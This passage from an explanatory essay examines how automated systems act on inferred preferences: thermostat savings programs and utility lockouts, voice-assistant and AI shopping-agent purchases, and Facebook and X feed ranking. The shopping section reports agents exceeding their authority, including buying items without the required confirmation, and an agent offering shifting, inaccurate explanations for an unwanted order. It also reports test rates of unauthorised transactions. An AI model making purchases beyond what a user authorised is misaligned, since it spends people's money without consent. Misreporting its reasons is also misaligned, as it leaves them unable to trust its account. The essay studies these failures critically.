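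The 5 percent can't be compared directly with the 1.7 overrides a day in California, because Blonz and colleagues counted only overrides in the six most expensive hours, and only on days when the owner had not already put the schedule on hold. But their trial does suggest why the savings in California were so small. The Honeywell thermostat depended on people choosing energy-saving temperatures and keeping to them, while Eco+ made the change itself and most people let it stand. It is less clear how far this shows consent. The average strength setting stayed just below the default of 4, and 72 percent of households never changed their first choice. Blonz and colleagues argue, reasonably, that people who override occasionally are not simply stuck with a default, but someone who knows how to change the temperature may never have found the Eco+ menu.

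Blonz and colleagues also measured discomfort, which few energy studies attempt. For each hour, they took the difference between the indoor temperature and the household's "preferred" temperature, and counted it only if a sensor had detected movement at home. They inferred the preferred temperature from the household's own settings at the same time of the week in July, before the trial. By this measure, Eco+ increased discomfort by about a fifth of a degree at peak times. Almost all of the increase was among the third of households who were home most, whose discomfort rose by an average of about half a degree through the day. The other two-thirds had no measurable loss of comfort.

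This measure gives each household a single preferred temperature. Suppose the couple who like 68°F and 74°F had settled on 71°F in July, and Eco+ then raised the house to 73°F. The study would record two degrees of discomfort, but the person who likes 74°F would now be one degree off instead of three, and the other would be five degrees off instead of three. So the true effect on people could be better or worse than the study's average, and thermostat records can't show which.

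### When the electricity company changes the temperature

Eco+ responds to the price the owner pays for electricity, and the owner keeps the savings. In a demand response program, the electricity company or its contractor changes the temperature to get a reliable reduction in grid load, and the household receives a payment or a prize in return.

Many Texans discovered these programs in June 2021, when the state's grid operator asked people to save electricity during hot weather. KPRC 2's *Local residents say smart thermostats were controlled remotely* (2021) describes a family in Galveston whose house became uncomfortably hot. They found in the thermostat's activity log that the utility company had started a "saving event". Another resident, Brandon English, told reporters that his wife had turned the temperature down before she and their baby daughter took a nap. According to Government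 Technology, the house had reached almost 80°F when he came home, and his wife received an alert about the three-hour event only after she and the baby had woken up sweating.

Both thermostats were part of Smart Savers Texas, a program run by EnergyHub. According to Gizmodo's *Texas power companies are remotely raising temperatures*, the Houston utility CenterPoint Energy said it held a test on June 16 from 2 p.m. to 5 p.m. and told EnergyHub to reduce its customers' consumption. Customers had agreed to "brief, limited adjustments" in return for entry into a $5,000 sweepstakes. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram reports that a similar EnergyHub program can adjust thermostats by up to four degrees for one to four hours on a weekday afternoon, two to eight times a summer.

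The television host Tucker Carlson said that power companies were doing this without people's permission. Mulder (2021) rated the claim false in *Tucker Carlson distorts Texas' smart thermostat energy conservation programs*. EnergyHub told Mulder that everyone who joins sees the terms, accepts them and receives emails about the application. Customers can also opt out of any single event. However, the English family's thermostat had come with a home security package, and Mulder could not find out why they didn't know about the program. Opting out is also little use to someone who is asleep when the event begins and gets the alert afterwards.

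The number of homes affected in Texas is unclear. Mulder reports that about 150,000 customers had joined a program in San Antonio and about 33,000 households had joined one in Austin, but gives no figure for EnergyHub's program.

On August 30, 2022, the Colorado electricity company Xcel Energy locked about 22,000 customers' thermostats for several hours, according to Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'*. Some people reported indoor temperatures as high as 88°F. The customers had joined AC Rewards, a program that paid $100 for enrolling and $25 a year. Members could normally override Xcel's changes, but not in an "energy emergency", as the Washington Examiner's *Power company restricts Denver customers’ thermostats over ‘energy emergency’* (2022) explains.

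It was the first such emergency in the program's six years. Xcel blamed an unexpected outage in Pueblo combined with hot weather and heavy use of air conditioning. Its vice president of customer solutions, Emmett Romine, told Denver7 that the program was voluntary and that it was "a bit uncomfortable for a short period of time" but very helpful. Tony Talarico, who had tried to cool his partner's house in Arvada, said he had not known that Xcel could lock the thermostat. He had seen similar messages before and had always been able to override them.

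### What joining a program says about the hottest day

Xcel locked the thermostats to meet its own goal, under a contract that allowed it to. It had not inferred that its customers wanted a hot house, so the lock was not a misinference in the usual sense. Enrolment does not prove that people were happy with what happened on August 30.

Someone who joined at the start and stayed for six years would have received roughly $250 and been locked out once. Even if that person would have paid $100 that day to escape the lock, joining was still a good deal. So a customer can sensibly join the program and still hate the afternoon when it locks them out. Joining shows, at most, that they preferred the program as a whole to not being in it.

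Even that is true only if they knew what was in the package. Talarico had learned from experience that he could override the thermostat, and a choice can't reveal someone's preference about a term they have never heard of. In a shared home, the person who accepted the terms may not be the one who is hot. English's wife turned the temperature down shortly before her nap, which is about as clear evidence of what she wanted that afternoon as a thermostat can record.

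There is still a good argument for the lock. If customers can leave the program when the grid is short of power, the company can't count on them, and people who never joined may lose power. But this is an argument for holding customers to an agreement, and it applies even if they would all rather have air conditioning. It also makes telling them about the lock before they sign up more important.

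A lock prevents the company from counting overrides to see how many people objected, as it can during an ordinary event, unless it also records failed attempts. The membership rules can distort the figures for ordinary events too. Google publishes CenterPoint's conditions for Nest owners, which allow the utility to remove customers who take part in no events for a whole season, including those who opted out every time. This is reasonable for a company paying for reductions, but it removes the people who object most, so a low override rate among the remaining members is weak evidence that customers in general don't mind.

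Electricity companies can also ask customers to adjust their thermostats themselves. On August 7, 2025, Xcel Energy (2025) asked its Colorado customers to set theirs to 78°F or higher from 3 p.m. until 10 p.m. Such requests can reduce electricity use. In the Californian experiments, homes with smart thermostats used 4 percent less than the comparison group on the 18 days when their utility issued an alert. But Brandon and colleagues found no significant effect when the alerts came from the state's grid operator, and they could not explain the difference.

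## Purchases nobody intended, from voice assistants to shopping agents

When software buys something by mistake, the purchase is usually harder to undo than a wrong thermostat setting, and the software's owner may first learn of it from a bank alert or a parcel on the doorstep. Voice assistants were ordering goods by 2017. Shopping agents, AI systems that can choose goods and place orders on a person's behalf, are newer and can use many shops' websites.

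An automated purchase takes five steps. Imagine that someone near a smart speaker remarks that the coffee is running out.

1. Detecting a request. The software has to work out whether the remark is an order or just conversation.
2. Identifying who made it. The voice may belong to the account holder, a child or an actor on television.
3. Choosing the product and quantity. Past orders may point to a brand, but they don't show whether the household wants one bag this time or six.
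4. Deciding whether to confirm. A confirmation step is a point at which a system must get a person's approval before it acts.
5. Paying. The software charges a card that somebody saved earlier, often for a different purpose.

A mistake in the first three steps costs nothing if a confirmation step catches it, so most unwanted purchases involve at least two failures.

### The dollhouse and the television report

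In early January 2017, news outlets reported that a six-year-old girl in Dallas had asked Alexa, the assistant in Amazon's Echo speakers, for a dollhouse. Her family received one costing more than $150, along with four pounds of sugar cookies. The girl did want a dollhouse, and Alexa recognized her request correctly, but the software wrongly treated it as an order from the adult whose card it charged.

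Amazon said at the time that a voice order went through only after someone answered "yes" to a confirmation question. If so, the girl probably said yes too. The system accepted a yes from anyone, so the question could not catch this kind of error. Amazon also offered an optional spoken code, which would have stopped a child who didn't know it.

The San Diego television station CW6 covered the story, and its presenter Jim Patton repeated the girl's request on air, including the word "Alexa". Viewers then told the station that their Echos had tried to order dollhouses. Here the error came at the first step, since nobody in those living rooms had asked for anything. Patton later said he didn't think any of the orders had gone through. That fits Amazon's description, because the broadcast would not have answered the confirmation question.

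The family in Dallas reported a completed order. In San Diego, viewers told the station about attempted orders, but the number of attempts is unknown. Claims that a news broadcast caused dollhouse purchases all over the city are hearsay.

### A child's tap as a parent's consent

Amazon's app store also failed to identify the buyer, on a much larger scale. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued the company in July 2014 over games that were often free to download but sold virtual goods, such as coins, for 99 cents to $99.99. According to the FTC, when Amazon introduced these purchases in November 2011, it charged the card on the account without asking for a password. In practice, the company treated a tap by anyone holding the tablet as the account holder's consent.

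Amazon tightened the rules in stages. From March 2012 it required a password for any single purchase over $20, but a child could still make any number of smaller purchases without one. In 2013 it began asking for the password more often, but entering it once could allow further purchases without a password for up to an hour. A parent who approved one purchase might therefore have unknowingly allowed others.

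In April 2016, federal judge John Coughenour ruled that Amazon had unlawfully billed parents for their children's purchases without the parents' informed consent. He later rejected the FTC's request for a $26.5 million lump sum and told Amazon to refund customers who made claims. Both sides dropped their appeals in April 2017. More than $70 million in charges was eligible for refunds, which is the most customers could claim rather than the amount Amazon repaid.

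A court ruling after a contested case is much better evidence than a news story about one family. The taps really happened, and the children presumably wanted the coins, but Amazon was wrong to count a child's choice as the parent's. (The FTC's later case over enrolment in Amazon Prime concerned the screens that adults clicked through.)

### Two egg orders and a swimsuit

Shopping agents take instructions in ordinary sentences, which makes it harder to tell a request for information from an order. In The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025), the columnist Geoffrey Fowler describes testing Operator, an OpenAI agent that used its own web browser. He asked it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered" and logged it in to grocery delivery services so it could search. He didn't think about the credit cards saved in those accounts.

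Operator found eggs for $5.99 at a shop with a $20 minimum order. Fowler said it could add more eggs to check the final price, but it switched to Instacart instead, and he walked away from his computer. A few minutes later, his phone alerted him to a purchase. Operator had bought a dozen eggs for $13.19, and the delivery, service and priority fees, tip and bag brought the total to $31.43.

The first failure was treating Fowler's request to see a price as a request to buy. Someone who asks for the cheapest eggs and gives a delivery address probably does want eggs, but that doesn't mean they want the agent to buy whatever it finds. The choice of product is harder to judge. Reaching the $20 minimum with $5.99 cartons would have taken four of them, or $23.96 before any fees, so Instacart may have been a reasonable place to look for a single dozen.

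Operator also skipped the confirmation step. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* states that the agent should ask for approval before submitting an order. Its instructions, which the programmer Simon Willison published (Willison, in *ChatGPT Operator system prompt*), were to confirm before the final step of a purchase but not before adding items to a cart. This spares the user a question about every item, but gives them only one prompt, at the end, to catch any earlier mistakes. OpenAI admitted that Operator had fallen short of its safeguards and said it was examining why the agent "occasionally" didn't ask, which suggests that Fowler's case was not the only one.

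The second egg order went wrong at a different step, when the agent chose the product and quantity. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy*, reports that in November 2026 the investor Matt Smith gave an agent a photo of his shopping list, which had no eggs on it, and received 72 eggs. Smith did intend to buy groceries, but the agent had put four cartons of 18 eggs in his cart. In its messages, the agent referred to "the cart you checked out". If that is accurate, Smith had a chance to notice the eggs and missed it.

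The agent first suggested that it had misread the line for eggs. When Smith replied that there was no such line, it wrote that it had added the eggs for no reason. Neither message is good evidence of the cause, especially since training on users' ratings can favour an agreeable apology over an accurate one. The error would be a malfunction if the agent misread the photo, but a misinference if it guessed from earlier orders.

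An agent can also misread a shopping list. In a June 2025 test by the newsletter Understanding AI, Operator read "Bananas (5)" as "Bananas 15" and left out the Cheerios. After the tester corrected its list, Operator still put only 13 of the 16 items in the cart. ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI released the next month, did much better.

InternetUA's *ШІ-агенти зливають особисті дані та купують без дозволу* (2026) describes a case similar to Operator's purchase of eggs. A user who had returned a swimsuit wanted only help finding a replacement. Her agent ordered one without the usual confirmation and paid with the refund. Her return and her request both suggested that she would buy another swimsuit, but she had not yet chosen one.

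*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of agent failures, has a category for this mistake, in which the agent turns a request for information into an action with consequences.

Each of the three agent purchases is a single anecdote, and the evidence for them varies in strength. Fowler gave a first-hand account with an itemised bill, and OpenAI acknowledged the error. The report of the 72 eggs relies on a screenshot Smith posted on X. The swimsuit story is the weakest, because InternetUA took it from another Ukrainian site, itechua.com, and names neither the agent nor the shop.

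### How often agents overstep in tests

Before releasing Operator, OpenAI tested it without safeguards on 100 typical tasks, such as shopping and managing email (*Operator System Card*, 2025). Operator made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Users could have reversed eight of them within minutes, but the other five were harder to undo or possibly severe, including a wrong item in a food delivery.

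OpenAI then trained Operator to ask for confirmation. In a separate test of 607 tasks, Operator asked in 92 percent of the cases where it should have. OpenAI estimates that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90 percent. Since that is close to 92 percent, OpenAI seems to assume that people notice nearly every mistake when asked to confirm.

Later models more reliably ask the user before spending money. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that, in a test, ChatGPT Agent asked before every financial transaction. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, a larger model released a year later, did so 98 percent of the time.

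OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports less reassuring results from a harder test, which measured how often models made unauthorised transactions in simulated workplaces, with and without written instructions on when to get the user's approval.

| Model | Without confirmation instructions | With them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.5% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 24.6% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.0% | 7.4% |
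| GPT-6 Astra | 6.8% | 4.3% |

The instructions cut Sol's rate by about four-fifths. Astra did slightly better without them than Sol did with them, so training can achieve much of what the instructions do. None of these figures is a rate for ordinary shopping, because OpenAI deliberately gave the models ambiguous requests and easily confused options. This probably also explains why Sol asked before 98 percent of transactions in one test but made unauthorised ones in 7.4 percent of cases in another.

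Researchers outside the companies found overstepping in every system they tested. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. The tasks covered online shopping and nine other areas. The researchers gave every task to four models, each with two levels of reasoning effort and three kinds of agent software, for 6,864 runs in all.

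The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2 percent of runs. The rate for individual combinations ranged from 10.5 to 26.6 percent, and extra reasoning made almost no difference overall. Even among completed runs, 19.1 percent included something the user had not authorised. Measuring only whether an agent finishes the shopping would miss this.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0 percent of runs, compared with 21.6 percent for the rest. The difference remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, the software, the reasoning effort and the task area. This doesn't prove that asking reduced overstepping, because agents may ask more often in tasks where the limits are clearer. The simulated user in the test also refused every out-of-bounds proposal, which a distracted shopper may not do.

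The researchers built the tasks from known failures and pressured the agents to repeat them, so the 19.2 percent figure is not an estimate of how often a shopper will get something unwanted. But they counted only the oversteps they had defined in advance, so they could have missed others.

User complaints give a rough idea of which error bothers people more. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classified 276 reports (4.2 percent) as cases where an agent took a consequential step without asking, and 81 (1.2 percent) as cases where it asked unnecessarily. These are shares of reported failures, not of all uses. Few people bother to post about a needless question, so the true ratio is probably less lopsided.

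### When an agent should ask first

An agent that always asks is slow to use, and one that never asks will sometimes buy the wrong thing. A simple rule compares the two costs. The agent should ask when

chance of a wrong order × cost of undoing it > cost of the interruption

Suppose an order has a 3 percent chance of being wrong, fixing a wrong order would cost $12, and the user would pay 20 cents to avoid a question (these figures are invented). The expected loss from not asking is 3% × $12 = $0.36, which is more than $0.20, so the agent should ask. At the same error rate, it should ask whenever fixing a wrong order would cost more than $6.67.

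| Order | Chance it is wrong | Cost of undoing it | Expected loss | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $12 of fresh food, no returns | 3% | $12 | $0.36 | Yes |
| $4 bottle of soap, not worth returning | 3% | $4 | $0.12 | No |
| $60 shoes, free returns | 3% | $5 of time | $0.15 | No |
| $60 shoes, final sale | 3% | $60 | $1.80 | Yes |
| $400 flight, no refund | 0.1% | $400 | $0.40 | Yes |

The price of a purchase matters less than how much of the money the buyer can get back. An agent can reasonably order the returnable shoes without asking, but check with the buyer before ordering the food, even though the food costs a fifth as much. If agents become more accurate, they should ask less often about the food, but they should still ask about the flight, where even one error in a thousand is too many.

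The chance of error also depends on the request, so an agent shouldn't use one average for all requests. If Operator had assigned a 10 percent chance that "find" did not mean "buy", and Fowler had no use for the eggs, the expected loss from buying them would have been 10% × $31.43, or about $3.14, more than fifteen times the cost of asking a question.

OpenAI took a broadly similar approach with Operator. It sorted the agent's actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse the result. It required confirmation for purchases and barred the agent from trading stocks.

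An unauthorised order can bother people beyond the money and time needed to undo it. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, found that they regretted unauthorised actions more than incorrect output. If the owner of the returnable shoes would also pay $5 to avoid feeling that software was spending their money without permission, the expected loss rises to $0.30 and the agent should ask.

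The rule assumes the person will notice the mistake. If they notice only half the time, a question about the $12 order saves 0.5 × $0.36 = $0.18 on average, less than the $0.20 it costs. People who see many questions are likely to read each one less carefully, so asking about the soap could make the question about the flight less useful.

A good approval request would state the items, the quantity, the full price and whether the shop takes returns. A user is more likely to notice a mistake in "Four cartons, 72 eggs" than in one line of a long cart. But the agent must have the facts right. Operator reported the price of Fowler's eggs as $19.68, probably because the checkout screen hid some of the fees. If it had asked him to approve the purchase, it might well have given him the same wrong figure.

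Users can also set rules in advance, but a rule for a whole category is crude. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised an agent through a scripted day in which some spending was necessary for their goals and some went beyond them. A rule that allowed or banned all spending would treat both kinds the same. A spending limit is better because it at least caps how much a mistake can cost.

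More specific advance approval can work well. KSL's *Your AI can shop for you* tested an Amazon tool that watches a product and buys it once the price falls far enough. The buyer has already chosen the product and the price, which removes most of the room for error. But by the time the price drops, the buyer may no longer want the product.

### Who pays for an unwanted order

In late 2026, it was unclear how far US protections against unauthorised charges covered a mistake by a customer's own agent. Federal rules let credit card holders dispute unauthorised charges and certain billing errors. An unauthorised charge is, roughly, one made by a person who had no actual, implied or apparent authority to use the card, and from which the cardholder gets no benefit. This definition clearly covers a thief's purchases, but it is much harder to apply to an agent that the cardholder set up and logged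 in to a shop, because the shop had good reason to think the agent was allowed to buy.

In October 2026, KSL reported that Bank of America, Capital One, ING and other banks were urging customers to be careful about what they let shopping assistants do. The banks say that customers who authorise an agent to buy things may have to pay the charge even if the agent misunderstands them.

Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, published the following month, says more firmly that banks treat the purchase as authorised, as if the customer had lent the card to a friend. It says American Express is the only card provider that offers protection against incorrect purchases by AI. The article relies heavily on Aaron Painter, whose company, Nametag, sells identity checks, so it is better evidence of the advice people were getting than of settled law. Painter recommends giving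 an agent its own account with a limited balance.

Shops may end up paying for some of the mistakes shopping agents make. Fortune's *AI shopping agents are coming no one is ready for them* (2026) quotes one view that liability was "being negotiated company to company", with no common standards. In another of its examples, a loyal Gap customer whose agent buys an unwanted blazer would probably complain to Gap and expect a refund, whatever the shop's terms and conditions said.

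According to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* (2026), some US banks were blocking other companies' agents from customer accounts, even when customers had given the agents their login details. The banks were also exploring controlled ways to let agents in.

Visa is developing payment systems for agents that include spending limits and approval controls. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a shared set of rules for payments made by agents, records the information each participant received.

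Accurate records of an agent's purchase can still leave a dispute over it unresolved. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), by Aashis Luitel, gives a hypothetical example in which someone tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one. The retailer has a record of the order from the customer's account, the agent company has a record of the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has a record of the charge, but nothing connects the charge to the instruction.

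The reason is partly technical. To let an agent use a shop, a customer often approves an access token, which is data that the shop accepts as proof of permission. The customer may have approved it weeks ago for purchases in general. If the customer tells the agent today not to buy, that instruction stays with the agent company, and the shop receives only a valid token.

According to Luitel, a better system would tie the customer's account to a particular agent and task, turn the request into limits that other companies can check, and link the records of everyone involved. It would check those limits before each action and make later changes to the records detectable. For the shirt, the limits might be 15 minutes of searching and no purchase, and the customer would approve them before the agent started.

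The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in the US Senate in July 2026, would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records. It would also direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to identify or develop standards for verifying that a user had delegated authority. But it would not expressly require a chain of evidence across the different companies.

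Even a complete chain of records would establish only what the buyer had authorised. If Smith did check out his own cart, the records would correctly show that he had approved four cartons of eggs on his own account, even though he didn't want them.

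## Feeds that read reactions as approval: Facebook and X

Social media feeds learn from actions that are usually smaller and less deliberate than a purchase, such as tapping an emoji or typing an annoyed reply, and the company's employees have to decide how much each one counts. The documents that Frances Haugen disclosed show how Facebook's employees set these weights, and what happened when they counted an angry reaction as a stronger sign of approval than a like.

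### Weights in a little over a month

In 2017, people were liking, commenting on and resharing Facebook posts less than before, and for years they had been writing fewer posts of their own. Hagey and Horwitz report in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* that people inside the company feared users might eventually leave. Data scientists "never really figured out why metrics declined", one of them wrote in 2020, but they thought the growing amount of professional video was probably part of the problem.

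In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that the News Feed would favour interaction with friends and family, which he said was better for people than passively watching videos. Employees had quickly built the new measure, which they called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* describes an internal note from December 2017 about how to set the weights rigorously "in a little over one month". Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. It also ran experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many new posts people would write.

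The note gives these weights for the first half of 2018:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| RSVP to an event | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment counted as significant if it contained at least five different words or similar units of text. Facebook could then multiply the total by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. Hagey and Horwitz give slightly different figures for event invitations, so the documents may describe more than one version of the scoring.

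The emoji reactions were "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry". *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports Facebook's reasoning that choosing one took an extra step and showed a stronger emotional response than a like. In public, the company said only that reactions counted "a little more than likes".

With a like worth one point and an angry or "love" reaction worth five, a post with 100 likes scores 100. A post with 10 likes and 30 angry reactions scores 10 + (30 × 5) = 160 and ranks higher, although fewer than half as many people responded to it. It would have scored the same with 30 "love" reactions instead of the angry ones. A feed ranks by predicted actions rather than by counts, but the weights have the same effect.

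In a public reply to a user, Zuckerberg once encouraged people to press "angry" to show that they disliked something. Pressing it made Facebook more likely to show them similar posts.

The research behind the weights was mostly about people who write posts and those who respond to them. But a ranking score determines what other people see, and an argument that keeps its participants busy may be unpleasant for everyone else reading it. Jenna Burrell of the research organisation Data & Society told Metz that the surveys also seemed not to cover the content of posts or comments.

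### Warnings from staff, publishers and parties

One employee asked, as a "devil's advocate", whether weighting reactions so heavily would put more controversial posts than agreeable ones in the feed (Nieman Lab, 2021). Merrill and Oremus report a similar warning about spam and clickbait, to which a colleague replied, "It's possible."

The new formula did some of what Facebook wanted. It slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. Users also found posts from close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. But in repeated surveys during the summer of 2018, many users said the quality of their feeds had declined.

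That autumn, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were spreading while articles about animals and self-care struggled. A BuzzFeed list of things that "almost all white people are guilty of saying" had received 16,000 comments, many of them from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. In November, a Facebook researcher found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and that the pattern held for many of 13 other popular publishers and sites.

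Political parties in several European countries made similar complaints. In an April 2019 report, Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated the new formula had led it to shift from half negative posts to 80 percent. Publishers and parties had reasons to blame Facebook for their own choices, and BuzzFeed had lost traffic, but the Polish team was also admitting that it had made its own posts more negative.

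Facebook's own data scientists provided stronger evidence in 2019, when they found that angry reactions were "much more frequent" on posts containing political or health misinformation, toxic political content and low-quality news. This correlation doesn't establish that the weight on anger caused those posts to spread, but it makes counting an angry reaction as five likes hard to defend.

That year, another data scientist discovered that ranking scores had no upper limit. The average post scored a few hundred points, but a few reached a billion. Facebook's usual penalty for a post it considered harmful was to halve its score. A post with a billion points would still have 500 million, enough to reach the top of the feed.

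### From five points to zero

Facebook first reduced the weight of the reactions in 2018, when it made each of the five count as four likes. This would not have changed the ranking in the example above, because the angry post stays ahead of the post with 100 likes at any weight above three.

| Period | Weight of "angry" | Weight of "love" | 10 likes and 30 "angry" | 10 likes and 30 "love" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
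| 2017 | 5 | 5 | 160 | 160 |
| From 2018 | 4 | 4 | 130 | 130 |
| During 2020 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 55 | 55 |
| From autumn 2020 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 70 |

In 2019, Facebook staff proposed weighting reactions differently. "Angry", "wow" and "haha" appeared more often on toxic posts, while "love" and "sad" seemed safer. Managers rejected a worldwide change at the last minute. One employee later wrote that "the voice of caution won out by not trying to distinguish different reaction types". Equal weights assumed that readers wanted posts that angered them as much as posts they loved, even though the weights looked neutral.

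Further research found that people consistently disliked getting angry reactions to their own posts. In July 2020, staff asked the communications department whether a weight of 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend to outsiders, and settled on 0.

After the change, company data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence. According to one document, users' activity did not change. If that is right, Facebook had gained nothing by tolerating these posts. However, Merrill and Oremus don't describe how the company measured this, and Facebook changed other weights at about the same time. For instance, it stopped counting single-character comments, which had been worth 15 likes.

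### What Facebook and its defenders replied

Facebook disputed that it had rushed out an untested formula. A spokeswoman told Metz that MSI was not a "sea change", because the feed had already taken likes, comments and shares into account. She said the formula was based on a "significant amount of internal and external research", and that Facebook had run three tests of it at different strengths on a subset of users before launch. The company had also kept refining MSI in response to research and feedback.

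Responding to the wider criticism, Facebook representative Andy Stone said that partisan divisions had been growing for decades, long before Facebook existed. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will exploit any optimisation, and that Facebook had a team to find and limit the damage. Dani Lever, another representative, said the company was working to reduce content that creates negative experiences, including posts with a disproportionate number of angry reactions.

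The tests and the one-month deadline are compatible. A short trial on some users can show whether they comment more, but not how a political party will write its posts once the formula applies to the whole country.

The other objection, to the Washington Post article by Merrill and Oremus, came from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. It pointed out that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so "love" had far more influence on which posts Facebook promoted. The article's own figures support this. It cites a 2020 document that counted 63 billion likes, 11 billion "love" reactions and 429 million "angry" reactions per week. At five points each, the "love" reactions would total 55 billion points and the "angry" ones about 2 billion.

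In Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You*, the writer admits missing, on a first reading, that all five emojis had the same weight. The original article states this, but its headline mentions only anger and can easily give the impression that Facebook singled it out for promotion. Techdirt's proposed rewrite wrongly says that Facebook cut only "angry" to four points in 2018, whereas the original article says that all the reactions still had equal weight. Oremus replied that the bigger story was how arbitrary early decisions become the status quo.

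The critics are right about the headline, but which posts get angry reactions matters more than the total number. Angry reactions made up a tiny share of all reactions, yet they account for 150 of the second post's 160 points in the example.

### An audit of Twitter's timeline

Facebook's documents contain little about whether people wanted the posts that made them angry. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) asked users of Twitter (renamed X in July 2023) this question in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*.

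In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users through an online platform for paid tasks. Participants installed a browser extension that hid the page while copying the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm had picked for them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then saw all of these tweets in random order. For each one, they judged the author's emotions, described their own, and said whether they wanted to see similar tweets.

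People choose whom to follow, and someone who follows angry accounts will see angry tweets under any system. Comparing the algorithm's selection with the chronological tweets therefore measures what the algorithm adds. The results are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the answers varied among the chronological tweets. By a common rule of thumb, a difference of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

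| Outcome | Algorithm's tweets compared with chronological ones |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

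Among political tweets alone, the difference in expressed anger was 0.75. Readers might have misjudged authors they disagreed with, so Milli and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge the tweets, and they found the same pattern.

Overall, users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, so it had learned something about what they wanted, but for politics it did worse than showing them the latest posts. Twitter's internal experiments had found that the algorithmic timeline made people spend more time on the service, which would usually be read as a revealed preference for it.

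The difference of 0.18 is small, and the sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users in general. The audit also covered only a single moment for each person. The algorithm has some influence on the chronological baseline too, because people tend to follow accounts it has shown them.

The audit measured how people felt just after reading each tweet, and evidence on longer-term effects is mixed. Milli and colleagues cite a study of Facebook and Instagram that found that the ranking algorithms had no significant effect on political polarisation. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned X users to an algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and made people's political opinions more conservative.

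### The same tweets, ranked by what users said

Milli and colleagues also ranked the tweets they had collected in a different way. They gave each tweet 1 point if the user wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not. Then they kept the ten highest-scoring of each user's roughly twenty tweets, breaking ties at random.

The new selection contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than Twitter's, and more happiness. It was also less partisan and less hostile, but almost all of the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

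The ranking scores tweets by what readers say they want, so it can't make a feed more civil than the reader wants it to be. If a reader says yes to a tweet attacking the other party and no to one attacking their own, the first gets 1 point and the second −1. The researchers found no significant difference between the two selections in how readers felt about either political side.

The small pool of tweets may have exaggerated the problem. Twitter's engagement algorithm had chosen about half of them, and there may have been few polite tweets from the other side to pick. In another variation, the researchers broke ties by favouring tweets without hostility towards an out-group. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side.

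The side effect may also be specific to politics. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with a study of Facebook that defined groups by race or religion, in which ranking by stated preference showed people less content from their own group. A real feed would face another difficulty, because it would have to predict the answers to questions that most users never see.

### Posts at odds with users' values

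*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared X's feed with what people say matters to them in life, instead of asking about individual posts. In September and October 2024, the researchers recruited 715 active American users, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. A survey measured each participant's values, based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic values, which includes tradition, caring and the preservation of nature. A language model trained on human judgments identified the same values in posts.

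The researchers then looked at posts from accounts each person followed, and calculated which values made a post more likely to appear in the "For You" feed. They ranked the 19 values by importance to the user and by how much the feed amplified them, then compared the two rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings, 0 no relationship and −1 opposite rankings.

The average correlation between users' values and the posts of accounts they followed, before any ranking, was 0.30. People had mostly chosen accounts that suited them. The average correlation between users' values and amplification was −0.15, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.17 to −0.13. It was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. In a replication, it was −0.20 for Democrats and slightly positive, at 0.04, for Republicans.

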